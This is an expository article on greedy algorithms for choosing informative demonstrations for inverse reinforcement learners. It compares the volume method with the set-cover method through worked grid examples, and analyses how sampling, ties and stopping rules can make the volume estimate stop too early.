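# Greedy algorithms for choosing informative demonstrations for inverse reinforcement learners

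## How a demonstration narrows down a reward

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's actions, assumes they serve some purpose, and looks for a numerical reward that would explain them. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, suggested using this to learn a skill from an expert or to find out what reward a natural system is optimizing.

Much of the field uses whatever demonstrations are available. A smaller line of work studies which ones a helpful teacher, who already knows the reward, should show. *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) illustrates the question with a road map. An agent prefers to reach its target through green shaded areas, and the teacher can start a demonstration at A, B or C. From A, taking the shaded road makes the preference clear. The route from B reveals nothing,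 and the route from C reveals only a preference about road length, even though the teacher makes no mistake in either.

Cakmak and Lopes proposed a greedy algorithm for choosing informative demonstrations, called the "volume method" here. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified flaws in it and proposed an alternative, the "set-cover method". Both methods use the same geometry, in which each action the teacher shows rules out part of the space of possible rewards.

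### Rewards, policies and feature counts

The setting is a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of acting over time. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after an action, a reward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the state must include everything about the past that affects the future, as Sutton and Barto (2018) explain in their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*.

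A policy assigns each state either an action or a probability for each available action. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ to the power t. At γ = 0.9, a reward three steps ahead is multiplied by 0.729. Some tasks have a terminal state, where the episode ends and the policy collects no further reward. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state.

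Both methods assume a linear reward, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s, such as its terrain, and the reward weights w give the worth of each feature. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) used the same form. It can represent rewards that are nonlinear in the state, because a feature can be any function of the state. The learner knows the features and how actions move it between states, so w is the only unknown.

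If the reward is linear, so is the return. The feature counts μ(s, a) are the expected discounted sum of features from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. The value of that action, usually written Q(s, a), is w·μ(s, a). For a fixed policy, the feature counts do not depend on w. They equal the features of the current state plus γ times the expected counts at the next state, so a computer can find them by solving a system of linear equations.

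### From a choice to a half-space

Suppose the teacher takes action a in state s. If the teacher makes no errors, a is at least as good as every alternative b, so Q(s, a) ≥ Q(s, b). Substituting the feature counts gives

w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0.

The bracket is a list of known numbers, so this is a linear inequality on the unknown w. Geometrically, it is a half-space constraint, which keeps only the weights on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. In a state with four actions, demonstrating one state-action pair yields three such constraints, one per rejected alternative. A demonstration can also be a trajectory, a sequence of state-action pairs, and then the constraints from all its pairs apply together.

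Now impose such constraints in every state at once. The weights that survive form the behavioural equivalence class of the policy, or BEC: all reward weights under which that policy is optimal. Each inequality tests only a single departure from the policy (take b once, then go back to following it), but that is enough, because a policy that no single departure can improve is optimal. Ng and Russell derived this result. For a finite set of states they put it in matrix form,

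(T(π) − T(a)) (I − γT(π))⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a,

where T(π) and T(a) hold the transition probabilities under the policy π and under always taking a. The inverse matrix times R is the list of state values under π, and the first bracket compares where π leads with where a leads. If a state has a tie, meaning two or more equally good best actions, Brown and Niekum's definition includes the inequalities for each of them.

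A set of demonstrations D also has a BEC, made from the constraints of the state-action pairs in D alone. It always contains the BEC of the teacher's policy, because its inequalities are a subset of the policy's. Adding a demonstration can shrink it but never enlarge it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding fact for several imperfect demonstrators, using the term "feasible reward set". *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) keeps Brown and Niekum's term and notes that optimal demonstrations covering every state recover the policy's BEC exactly. Usually far fewer demonstrations are enough, because many constraints are redundant, meaning that removing one would not enlarge the BEC.

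### A grid with six cells

Brown and Niekum's smallest example is a grid of two rows and three columns. The top middle cell is grey and the other five are white, including the top left cell, which is terminal. An agent can move up, down, left or right, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. There are two features, one per colour, with weights w = (w0, w1), where w0 is the reward for being in a white cell and w1 is the reward for being in the grey one. The discount factor is 0.9.

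The teacher's policy heads for the terminal cell and avoids the grey one. From the top right cell, that means going down, left along the bottom row and up, when the straight route through grey is two moves shorter. The detour visits five white cells, counting the start and the terminal cell. The straight route visits white, grey, white. For the detour to be at least as good,

w0 + γw0 + γ²w0 + γ³w0 + γ⁴w0 ≥ w0 + γw1 + γ²w0.

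Cancel the terms common to both sides and divide by γ:

(1 + γ² + γ³)w0 ≥ w1, which at γ = 0.9 is 2.539·w0 ≥ w1.

The other constraint comes from the walls. In the bottom left cell the policy moves up and ends the episode, for a return of w0 + γw0. Bumping into the wall first and then moving up returns w0 + γw0 + γ²w0. Moving up immediately is at least as good only if γ²w0 ≤ 0, which means w0 ≤ 0. If white cells had a positive reward, the agent would get a higher return by delaying the end of the episode.

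These two inequalities fully define the BEC. Five non-terminal cells with three rejected actions each give fifteen constraints, and twelve of them reduce to w0 ≤ 0. The remaining three involve the grey cell: w1 ≤ 2.539·w0 from the top right, w1 ≤ w0 from the bottom middle, and w1 ≤ 0.1·w0 from the grey cell itself, where the rejected action is to bump into the wall and stay on grey for another step. Because w0 is zero or negative, the first of these implies the other two. White cells therefore have zero or negative reward, and the grey cell's penalty is at least 2.539 times as large as a white cell's. Without discounting, the factor would be exactly 3, because the detour visits three white cells in place of the grey one.

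The same arithmetic gives what a learner can conclude from one complete trajectory, depending on the start.

| Start cell | Actions in the trajectory | Constraints on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Top right | 4 | w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ 2.539·w0 (the whole BEC) |
| Bottom right | 3 | w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ w0 |
| Bottom middle | 2 | w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ w0 |
| Bottom left | 1 | w0 ≤ 0 |
| Top middle (grey) | 1 | w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ 0.1·w0 |

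So one trajectory from the top right cell narrows down the reward as much as the full policy would. A trajectory from the bottom right passes through three of the same cells but leaves much more open, including the possibility that grey and white cells have the same reward. This is because it misses the one state where avoiding grey requires a longer route. Cakmak and Lopes found the same in their own mazes. The most informative trajectories there began near the point where two routes were almost equally good.

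The first state-action pair of the top right trajectory, moving down, already yields both non-redundant constraints. Rejecting the move left gives the one about grey, and rejecting a bump into the wall gives w0 ≤ 0. But the feature counts in these constraints assume that the agent follows the teacher's policy after the first action, and a learner that has seen only one action does not know that policy. For example, the weights (1, 0) reward staying on white. A learner that works out its own best continuation finds moving down and bumping into the wall equally good under these weights, each with a value of 10, so the single pair does not rule them out. The complete trajectory does, because it ends by entering the terminal cell, which no agent with those weights would choose. In a deterministic world like this one, trajectories that run to the end avoid this problem with single pairs.

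### The teaching problem

Brown and Niekum state the teacher's task as an optimization problem. The teacher knows the true weights w and the optimal policy π that goes with them. The learner receives demonstrations D, infers weights ŵ by inverse reinforcement learning, and adopts a policy π̂ that is optimal for ŵ. The policy loss is the return given up as a result, measured by the true reward:

Loss(w, ŵ) = w·(μ(π) − μ(π̂)),

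where μ(π) stands for the feature counts of a whole policy, averaged over the possible starts. The teacher wants the smallest D for which this loss is at most ε. The size of D can be a number of state-action pairs or a number of trajectories, and the two can rank the same lessons differently.

The grid shows what ε does. Let the true weights be (−1, −4), and suppose the learner has seen only the trajectory from the bottom right and chooses (−1, −2), which is consistent with that trajectory. The learner now acts correctly everywhere except in the top right cell, where it goes through grey. The true return from there is −5.41, compared with −4.10 for the detour. If all five non-terminal cells are equally likely starts, the average loss is about 0.26. This loss is acceptable if ε = 0.3, but if ε = 0 the teacher would have to show the detour.

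No set of demonstrations can determine w itself, and the learner does not have to recover it. Doubling every weight changes no decision, so w and 2w produce the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere also fits anything the teacher does, because it makes every policy optimal. Kim and colleagues remove the ambiguity of scale by making the rewards sum to one, but this still allows constant rewards, which explain nothing. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the reward stays unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. This matters little for a learner that only has to act well. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own reward, even though it may never recover that reward.

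The teacher aims for the BEC because it often cannot predict which of the weights consistent with D a particular learner will pick, so the safe course is to shrink the set until any pick would do. Brown and Niekum's first proposition is that any weights in the policy's BEC give zero policy loss, provided the resulting reward is not the same in every state. This is slightly too strong as worded. The weights (0, −1) satisfy both constraints of the grid and give a reward that varies between states, but white cells get zero reward, so bumping into a wall forever is as good as finishing. A learner that broke the tie that way in the bottom left cell would collect −10 under the true weights (−1, −4), where the teacher collects −1.9. The proposition does hold for weights strictly inside the BEC, where the teacher's action has a higher value than every alternative that differs from it in feature counts.

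In another respect, the BEC is stricter than the teaching problem requires. It includes constraints from every state, even those the agent would never reach from any permitted start, and it does not account for an ε above zero. If every episode in the grid began in the bottom right cell, the learner's mistake in the top right would not reduce its reward.

### Why the teacher chooses greedily

Trying every set of demonstrations to find the smallest adequate one is infeasible because n candidates have 2ⁿ subsets. A nine-by-nine grid with one candidate per cell gives about 2.4 × 10²⁴ subsets, and the teacher would have to solve an inverse reinforcement learning problem for each one to see what the learner would conclude.

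A faster exact method may not exist either. *On the Complexity of Teaching a Family of Linear Behavior Cloning Learners* (Bharti, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studies learners that copy the teacher's actions using a linear score, without inferring a reward. The geometry is almost the same as for learners that infer a reward, with the features of each action in place of feature counts. The paper proves that finding the smallest teaching set is NP-hard when there are more than two actions. (No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time.) The proof does not automatically apply to learners that infer a reward, but it gives little hope that their case is easier.

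Cakmak and Lopes, and later Brown and Niekum, therefore build the set one demonstration at a time. The teacher scores every remaining candidate by how much it would add to those already chosen, keeps the best, and repeats, never removing a demonstration once chosen. Picking ten demonstrations out of 81 this way takes 765 scorings. The volume method scores a candidate by how much it reduces the estimated volume of weights still possible, and the set-cover method by how many non-redundant constraints it newly covers.

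## Choosing demonstrations by shrinking the volume of possible rewards

The volume method comes from algorithmic teaching, the branch of learning theory that studies how few examples a helpful teacher needs. Before 2012, this field dealt with classification. *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) introduced its basic measure, the teaching dimension. The teaching dimension of a class of concepts is the number of labelled examples a teacher needs to rule out every concept but the correct one, when the correct one is the hardest in the class to teach.

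To teach a conjunction such as "red and square", a teacher can give two positive examples that differ in every irrelevant feature, which shows the learner that those features do not matter. One negative example for each relevant feature then shows that the rule requires it. *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* gives the total as r + 2 examples for r relevant features out of n, or n + 1 if every feature is relevant. Good teaching can greatly reduce the amount of data a learner needs. In one simple classification task described in *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018), a teacher needs two examples, while a learner would need roughly 1,000 random ones to get its error down to 0.001.

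Each example eliminates the concepts that do not fit it. If the concept class is finite, the teacher can count the wrong concepts that remain. Reward weights vary continuously, so infinitely many wrong weights may remain even after a good set of demonstrations. Cakmak and Lopes therefore measure the volume that the remaining weights fill.

Melo and Lopes (2021), in *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, call Cakmak and Lopes' algorithm the first machine teaching algorithm for sequential decision tasks. Walsh and Goschin (2012), in *Dynamic Teaching in Sequential Decision Making Environments*, extended the teaching dimension to a different sequential problem, in which the learner has to find out how the environment works. Their teacher may depart from the best policy. They give the example of a strong billiards player, who sets up easy shots and so rarely shows a learner the hard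 ones. Cakmak and Lopes' teacher always acts optimally and can only choose where to start, which in billiards would mean placing the balls.

### The algorithm step by step

The teacher first computes the optimal policy for the true reward weights, and the feature counts of every action under that policy. If the policy and the environment are deterministic, each start state has exactly one trajectory, and the algorithm runs as follows.

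1. Assume that every reward weight lies between −M and M. With k features, the possible weights then fill a k-dimensional box.
2. Draw N weight vectors uniformly at random from the box.
3. For each permitted start state, follow the optimal policy for a set number of steps. Combine the half-space constraints from this trajectory with those from the trajectories already chosen, and count the samples that meet them all.
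4. Add the trajectory that leaves the fewest samples.
5. Go back to step 3, unless the share of samples left is already small enough.

The count divided by N is a Monte Carlo (random sampling) estimate of the uncertainty volume, the share of the box that is consistent with the demonstrations. To test a sample against a constraint, the teacher multiplies each sampled weight by the corresponding difference in feature counts and checks that the sum is not negative. The teacher never has to run the learner's inverse reinforcement learning algorithm. Cakmak and Lopes also state a theorem about how close this greedy choice comes to the best set of the same size.

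The feature counts depend on the teacher's policy, so the score measures what a learner could rule out if it knew that policy or could sample from it. Melo and Lopes consider this assumption unrealistic in many cases.

The bound M has no effect on the score, although Cakmak and Lopes write that the bounds of the box depend on the task and should give the reward a meaningful scale. The boundary of every constraint passes through the origin, so doubling M enlarges the permitted region and the box in the same proportion. The shape of the box can change which of two trajectories scores better, because a box reaches further along its diagonals than along its axes and so gives more importance to rewards in which several features have weights of similar size. Larian and colleagues still measured a learner's uncertainty by volume in 2026, but inside a ball of radius 1.

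### The score on the six-cell grid

The six-cell grid has only two reward weights, w0 for white cells and w1 for the grey one, so the volume is an area and we can calculate it exactly with simple geometry. The box [−1, 1]² has area 4.

The trajectory from the bottom right cell shows that w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ w0. The remaining weights form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (0, −1) and (−1, −1). Its area is ½ × 1 × 1 = 0.5, or 12.5% of the box.

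The trajectory from the top right cell shows that w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ 2.539·w0. The second boundary is steeper and leaves the box at w0 = −1/2.539 = −0.394, so the remaining region is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (0, −1) and (−0.394, −1). Its area is ½ × 0.394 × 1 = 0.197, or about 4.9% of the box.

The other start cells follow in the same way.

| Start of the trajectory | Area left | Share of the box |
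|---|---|---|
| No demonstration yet | 4 | 100% |
| Bottom left | 2 | 50% |
| Top middle (grey) | 0.95 | 23.75% |
| Bottom middle | 0.5 | 12.5% |
| Bottom right | 0.5 | 12.5% |
| Top right | 0.197 | 4.9% |

The teacher picks the top right cell first. No second trajectory can improve on it, because the remaining 4.9% is the behavioural equivalence class (BEC) of the policy itself.

The algorithm estimates these shares from samples, without knowing the shapes. Suppose one sample is (−0.3, −0.5). Both weights are negative and −0.5 is below −0.3, so the sample is consistent with the trajectory from the bottom right. The trajectory from the top right rules the sample out because it requires w1 to be at most 2.539 × (−0.3) = −0.76, and −0.5 is above that limit.

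With N = 1,000, about 125 samples should remain after the weaker trajectory and 49 after the stronger one. The standard deviations of these counts are about 10 and 7, so 1,000 samples are easily enough to tell the two trajectories apart. Inside a ball, as in Larian and colleagues' version, the shares would be 12.5% and 6.0%. The stronger trajectory's share is larger in the ball than in the box because its triangle lies along an axis, where a box has relatively little area.

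### When several trajectories are optimal

When several actions tie for best in a state, a teacher may take any of them. Cakmak and Lopes assume a stochastic policy that gives each the same probability. One start state can then lead to many trajectories, some more informative than others, so the algorithm chooses in two steps. First, it selects the start state with the best expected score over the trajectories that the policy might produce from there. Then it generates K trajectories from that state and keeps the best one. It adds this trajectory to the lesson only if the score improves.

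Averaging in the first step can lead the teacher to a worse choice. Suppose start A has two equally likely trajectories, one leaving 10% of the box and the other 50%, while every trajectory from start B leaves 20%. The average for A is 30%, so the algorithm picks B and ends the round with 20%. But the teacher chooses which trajectory to show, so it could have shown the one from A that leaves 10%. Brown and Niekum's restatement of the algorithm avoids this problem by generating K trajectories from every start state and comparing them all directly.

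### When to stop

Cakmak and Lopes define their score as minus the share of samples that survive:

G(D) = −(number of samples that meet every constraint from D) / N.

With no demonstrations, G is −1, and it rises towards 0 as the demonstrations rule out more weights. The minus sign turns the task into a maximization problem, but it makes the stopping rule easy to misread. The published algorithm keeps adding demonstrations while G(D) < ε. If ε were a small positive number, as it usually is, this condition would always hold and the algorithm would never stop. So ε has to be negative, and a teacher who wants at most 5% of the box to remain must set ε = −0.05.

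On the grid, the algorithm stops after one trajectory, because the top right trajectory raises G to −0.049, above the threshold of −0.05. A slightly stricter threshold of −0.04 is impossible to reach, because the BEC fills 4.9% of the box and no demonstration of this policy can rule out any of it. With that threshold, the algorithm would repeat the same round forever without adding anything.

Brown and Niekum's version removes both difficulties. They define G as the positive share, which the teacher tries to make small. In their experiments, they drop the threshold and stop when no remaining trajectory lowers G, so they don't need to know how large the BEC is.

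### Four navigation tasks

Cakmak and Lopes tested the algorithm on two small grid maps with some squares blocked by obstacles. Each map has three features, and every open square has exactly one of them. On the first map, the agent has to reach a corner marked with a star, crossing light grey or dark grey squares on the way. The second map has a star in one corner and a diamond in another, both terminal, and the other open squares are light grey. They used each map for two tasks that differ only in their reward weights, and later gave the same four tasks to human teachers.

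The table combines the weights from Cakmak's *Guided Teaching Interactions with Robots* (2012) with the trajectories the algorithm chose and the share of the box that remained after them.

| Task | Reward weights | Trajectories chosen | Where they start | Share of the box left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Star 2, light −1, dark −1 | 1 | The farthest square from which both routes are equally long | 16% |
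| 2 | Star 2, light −1, dark −10 | 1 | Where a long light route and a short dark one are nearly balanced | 0.06% |
| 3 | Star 1, diamond 1, light −1 | 2 | Around the midpoint between the goals | 3.5% |
| 4 | Star 1, diamond 2, light −1 | 2 | Around a balance point away from the midpoint | 2.7% |

In all four tasks, the chosen trajectories start where the agent has two options of nearly equal value, because a choice between such options tends to rule out more weights. The boundary of a half-space constraint consists of the weights under which the rejected action would be exactly as good as the chosen one. If the rejected action is only slightly worse under the true weights, the boundary tends to pass close to them, and the constraint rules out even weights that are fairly similar to the true ones. The boundary is usually farther away when the rejected action is obviously bad, so the constraint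 rules out less.

The grid shows the same pattern. With true weights of (−1, −4), going through the grey cell lowers the agent's return by 1.31 if it starts at the top right and by 2.70 if it starts at the bottom middle. The top right cell, where the difference is smaller, gives the stronger constraint.

The best start state also depends on the reward. In Task 2, a trajectory from the square chosen for Task 1 would be less informative, because a learner could explain it by assuming that both terrains give the same reward. A trajectory from the square chosen for Task 2 rules this out, because the agent takes a much longer route to avoid the dark squares.

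Tasks 3 and 4 need two trajectories because a learner that sees the agent go only to the star might conclude that the agent is avoiding the diamond. In a simplified case without discounting, the star and the diamond are at opposite ends of a corridor, and every step costs c. If the agent starts one step closer to the star and goes there, the diamond can be worth at most c more than the star. If it starts on the next square, one step closer to the diamond, and goes to the diamond, the star can be worth at most c more than the diamond. Together, the two trajectories show that the goals differ in value by at most c. A trajectory that started beside the star, with the diamond eight steps farther away, would show only that the diamond is worth at most 8c more than the star.

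Under the weights in Task 4, the diamond is worth more than the star, so the agent will walk farther to reach it, and the balance point, where the agent has no preference, lies closer to the star. Without discounting, and if the agent collects each goal's reward only once, the balance point is where the diamond is exactly one step farther away than the star. Cakmak and Lopes write the opposite, that the balance point shifts towards the goal with the higher reward.

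### Comparison with random start states

Cakmak and Lopes then compared these lessons with trajectories from random start states. The random trajectories also followed the optimal policy, so the comparison isolates the effect of choosing where to start. They measured the uncertainty volume. They also trained a simulated learner with a gradient-based form of inverse reinforcement learning and measured the percentage of its actions that agreed with the true policy.

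The learner improved much faster with the chosen trajectories than with random ones in all four tasks. To reach a similar performance, random selection needed about 16 times as many trajectories in Tasks 1 and 2, and about 8 times as many in Tasks 3 and 4. The algorithm used one trajectory per task on the first map and two on the second, so random selection needed about 16 trajectories per task on either map. The lower ratio therefore does not mean that random teaching worked better on the second map. The learning curves in Cakmak's thesis also end at about 16 trajectories.

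Random teaching had more trouble with Tasks 2 and 4, where the weights are less balanced, probably because fewer start states reveal how much the weights differ. In Task 2, for example, most routes can show that the agent prefers light squares, but only a few show how far out of its way it will go to stay on them.

Every mistake lowers the percentage of correct actions equally, whether it adds one step to the agent's route or sends the agent to the wrong goal, so the percentage does not measure policy loss. The curves also range only from roughly 80% to 100%, so even the learners with poorly chosen trajectories acted correctly in most states. The better lessons improved behaviour in the remaining states, where the possible routes are almost equally good.

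These tests are very small, with two hand-made maps, three features and four sets of reward weights. They show that the volume score can identify informative start states, but they hardly test the greedy part of the algorithm. In Tasks 1 and 2, one trajectory was enough, so the algorithm only had to score the candidates once and take the best. In Tasks 3 and 4, it made only two choices. The tests also don't compare the algorithm with any other deliberate way of choosing start states, such as picking ones that are far apart, so some of its advantage may come from just avoiding uninformative or repeated trajectories.

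Even with three features, the teacher can need many samples. The chosen trajectory in Task 2 leaves only 0.06% of the box. If the teacher drew 10,000 random samples, about six would fall in that remaining region, and it would have to judge from those six whether another trajectory was worth adding. Cakmak and Lopes do not report the values of N, K or ε they used.

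## Why the volume estimate can stop too early

Cakmak and Lopes' four tasks needed only one or two trajectories each. Larger tasks need more, and after each trajectory the teacher has to decide whether anything is left to teach. Brown and Niekum found that the volume method often stops when the learner can still infer a reward that makes it act badly. Reducing the volume is a sound aim if there are no ties. The problems come from ties, the way the algorithm estimates the volume, and its stopping rule.

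### With exact volumes and no ties

Suppose the teacher can calculate volumes exactly, no state has a tie, and every constraint of the behavioural equivalence class (BEC) comes from at least one trajectory that the teacher could show. When the teacher stops because no trajectory would reduce the volume further, the remaining region must be the BEC.

To see why, suppose the region is still larger than the BEC when the teacher stops. Then it contains some weights u that violate a constraint the teacher has not shown yet. The true weights w lie strictly inside the region, because without ties every rejected action is strictly worse than the chosen one. A point a tiny distance from u towards w therefore also lies strictly inside the region, and it still violates the missing constraint. The same is true of every point in a small enough ball around it. A trajectory with that constraint would remove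 the ball, which has positive volume, so the teacher would not have stopped.

On the six-cell grid, for example, the trajectory from the bottom right leaves 12.5% of the box. The missing constraint, w1 ≤ 2.539·w0, would remove another 7.6%, so a teacher who had shown only this trajectory would continue. Under these conditions, choosing by volume cannot stop too early, though it may take more demonstrations than necessary.

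### Regions too small for the samples

The real algorithm counts random samples, so it detects a reduction only if a sample lies in the removed part. If a region fills a share v of the box, each sample misses it with probability 1 − v. All N samples miss it with probability (1 − v)ᴺ, which is close to e^(−Nv) when v is small. For v = 2⁻²⁰, or about one millionth, a million samples give Nv = 0.95, so the chance that they all miss the region is about 39%.

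This can stop the teacher in two ways. The remaining region may contain no samples, so the estimate is zero and nothing can lower it. Or the region may contain samples, but none in the part that a missing constraint would remove. If the algorithm uses the same N samples throughout, it is in effect teaching a learner that considers only those N rewards. It stops once it has ruled out all the wrong ones among them, even if infinitely many other wrong rewards remain.

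The problem gets worse as the number of features, k, grows. If the demonstrations reveal only the sign of each weight, each sign halves the region, so 2⁻ᵏ of the box remains, which for 20 features is the one millionth above. If all the weights are negative and the demonstrations also reveal their order from least to most negative, the share falls to 1/(2ᵏ·k!), because k weights can come in k! orders.

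| Features | Share left if the signs are known | Share left if the signs and the order are known | Expected samples in the smaller region, out of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 8 | 125,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 3,840 | 260 |
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 1 in 10.3 million | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 3.7 billion | 0.0003 |

The "1 in 8" for two features is the 12.5% that the bottom right trajectory leaves on the six-cell grid. Each feature that affects the teacher's choices adds constraints, but one that never does would not shrink the region.

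The teacher can reduce this risk by taking more samples. It needs about 3/v samples for a 95% chance of at least one landing in a region of share v. For the smaller regions in the table, that is 31 million samples with eight features and 11 billion with ten. Brown and Niekum increased N from ten thousand to ten million on grids with eight features, which helped, but the lessons were still too short.

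### When a tie makes the region flat

Suppose actions a and b tie in state s, and the teacher demonstrates both. Let d = μ(s, a) − μ(s, b) be the difference in their feature counts. Demonstrating a gives the constraint w·d ≥ 0 and demonstrating b gives w·d ≤ 0, so together they require w·d = 0.

With three features, the weights that satisfy this equation lie on a plane through the box. A plane has no volume, just as a line has no area. In general, a set of rewards with k − 1 dimensions may remain, but its k-dimensional volume is zero, so the algorithm has nothing left to reduce. More samples cannot help, because the exact volume is zero too. The learner has correctly inferred that the two actions are equally good, but it may have learned very little about the other rewards.

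Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a grid that contains red cells, grey cells and a terminal cell marked with a star. On this grid, the volume method stops with an uncertainty estimate of zero, although none of its demonstrations starts in the top right cell or gives any evidence about whether red is better than grey. The learner therefore cannot determine what to do from the top right cell.

Greedy selection makes this failure more likely. Once the teacher has shown one of two tied actions, showing the other reduces the volume to zero, the best possible score. The algorithm therefore chooses it over any demonstration that would leave some volume, even a more informative one.

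Not every tie causes this problem. If two equally long routes cross only white cells, their feature counts are the same, so d = 0 and the constraint becomes 0 ≥ 0, which rules out nothing. The program needs a small tolerance here, because a rounding error could otherwise make d slightly different from zero, and nearly every sample would then fail one of the two tests. A tie is harmful only when different features balance exactly. This almost never happens if the weights are random real numbers, but it easily happens if a person picks round ones. Cakmak and Lopes' Task 1, where light and dark squares have the same weight, may be an example. If the two equally good routes there cross different numbers of dark squares, also showing the second route would have reduced the volume from 16% of the box to zero.

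Brown and Niekum mention one remedy, teaching only a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in a given state. The learner loses no reward by copying it, because every tied action is optimal. But this may not be enough. Suppose light and dark squares are equally good, and the policy breaks ties by going up. In one state, going up may lead through light squares, which shows that light is at least as good as dark. In another, it may lead through dark squares, which shows the reverse. Together, these constraints make the region flat again, even though the teacher has shown only one action in each state.

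A teacher can avoid this by breaking ties consistently. The simplest way is to add a small random change to the true weights and demonstrate a policy that is optimal for the changed weights. If the change is small enough, this policy is also optimal for the true weights. The changed weights lie strictly inside this policy's BEC, so the BEC has positive volume and the argument for exact volumes applies again.

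Removing ties does not solve the sampling problem. Brown and Niekum also tested the volume method with a deterministic policy and a million samples, and it still chose too few demonstrations when there were ten or more features.

### A small volume can still allow a large loss

Cakmak and Lopes' original rule stops when the remaining share of the box passes a threshold. But the teacher wants to limit policy loss, and Brown and Niekum point out that a volume threshold does not do this unless the teacher tunes it for each task.

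Multiplying all the true weights by ten does not change the teacher's behaviour, so the constraints and the volume stay the same, but the loss from every mistake becomes ten times as large. On the six-cell grid, the learner that chose (−1, −2) after the bottom right trajectory lost 0.26 on average. If the true weights were (−10, −40) instead of (−1, −4), it would lose 2.6, although the trajectory would leave the same share of the box.

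The right threshold also depends on the number of features and on the reward. In a task with 20 features, a remaining share of one millionth may mean that the learner knows only the sign of each weight, not which feature carries the largest penalty. Even among Cakmak and Lopes' tasks, which all have three features, a threshold of 16% would suit Task 1, but in Task 2 it would allow a lesson that leaves more than 250 times as much volume as the one the algorithm chose.

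Brown and Niekum's algorithm stops when no trajectory lowers the estimate. This rule needs no threshold, but the decision to stop depends entirely on the samples. If a constraint would remove a part of the region that happens to contain no samples, the algorithm treats the constraint as redundant.

### Better ways to measure the volume

Brown and Niekum also object that exact volume calculation is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of counting problems with no known efficient algorithm. This is a problem when there are many features, but it may not be with eight. Chalkis, Emiris and Fisikopoulos (2019), in *Practical volume estimation by a new annealing schedule for cooling convex bodies*, put the limit of exact programs such as VINCI and qHull at about 15 dimensions. Calculating the volume exactly for every candidate in every round would be a lot of work for the teacher,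 but it would remove the sampling error on the eight-feature grids where Brown and Niekum found that the method fell short.

With more features, the teacher has to approximate the volume. Dyer, Frieze and Kannan found the first randomized algorithm that does this for any convex region in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of dimensions. According to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), that power was about 23, far too high for practical use. *Near-Optimal Oracle Bounds for Isotropic Rounding* (Liu, Stepin and colleagues, 2026) lowers it to about three, counting the number of times the algorithm tests whether a point is in the region.

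These algorithms measure a tiny region using a series of nested regions, each filling perhaps half of the one before. They estimate each ratio by sampling inside the larger region, then multiply the ratios to get the tiny region's share of the box. A region that fills 2⁻²⁰ of the box then takes about 20 easy estimates instead of one that is nearly impossible.

*Integrals over Gaussians under Linear Domain Constraints* (Gessner, Kanjilal and Hennig, 2019) used this idea in 500 dimensions to estimate a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁸. Plain sampling would need around 10³⁸ draws to hit the region once, but 16 samples per stage were enough to build a good series of nested regions. The paper measured probability under a normal distribution, whereas the volume method measures a region's share of a box. But a standard normal distribution is the same in every direction, so when all the boundaries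 pass through the origin, the probability equals the region's share of a ball, which Larian and colleagues use instead of a box.

Sampling inside a small region requires a different technique. Brown and Niekum mention hit-and-run sampling, which Chalkis and Fisikopoulos (2020) include in *volesti*, their software package for estimating volumes.

1. Start at a point inside the region.
2. Draw a line through the point in a random direction.
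3. Find where the line leaves the region on each side.
4. Jump to a random point on the line between those two ends, and repeat.

Every step stays inside the region, but successive points are close to each other, so it takes many steps to get a nearly independent sample. The number also depends on the region's shape. Banerjee, Bal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Volume of a Union of Convex Bodies*, prove that about n³(R/r)² steps are enough, where n is the number of features, R is the radius of a ball around the region and r is the radius of a ball inside it. With eight features and R/r = 10, this is about 51,000 steps, without the constants and logarithms in the formula. They note that practical programs stop after a fixed number of steps because the guaranteed numbers are prohibitively large, so these programs lose the guarantee.

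The estimates can still be accurate. Avis, Devroye and Deza (2026), in *On the volumes of the elliptope, metric polytope, and cut polytope*, compared estimates from volesti with exact volumes. In 21 dimensions, one shape filled about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ of a unit cube, and the average of 20 estimates was within 3% of the exact volume. The 20 runs took about five minutes in total. A million uniform samples from the cube would have missed the shape entirely about 78% of the time. But the software can become unreliable. In 190 dimensions, where no exact volume was available, the highest of 20 estimates for another shape was more than 2,600 times the lowest.

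A teacher could use hit-and-run without estimating the total volume. After choosing a demonstration, it would draw new samples from the region of weights that are still possible, however small, and score each candidate by the share of samples it removes. It could start sampling from the true weights, which always belong to the region and, if there are no ties, lie strictly inside it.

Brown and Niekum object that hit-and-run needs long runs and a region with an interior. A harmful tie leaves the region flat, with no interior, so almost any random line leaves it immediately and the walk cannot move. Liu and colleagues and Chalkis and colleagues also assume that the region is not flat. To avoid this problem, the teacher would have to either break ties consistently or find the equations that the ties impose and measure the volume within the remaining flat set.

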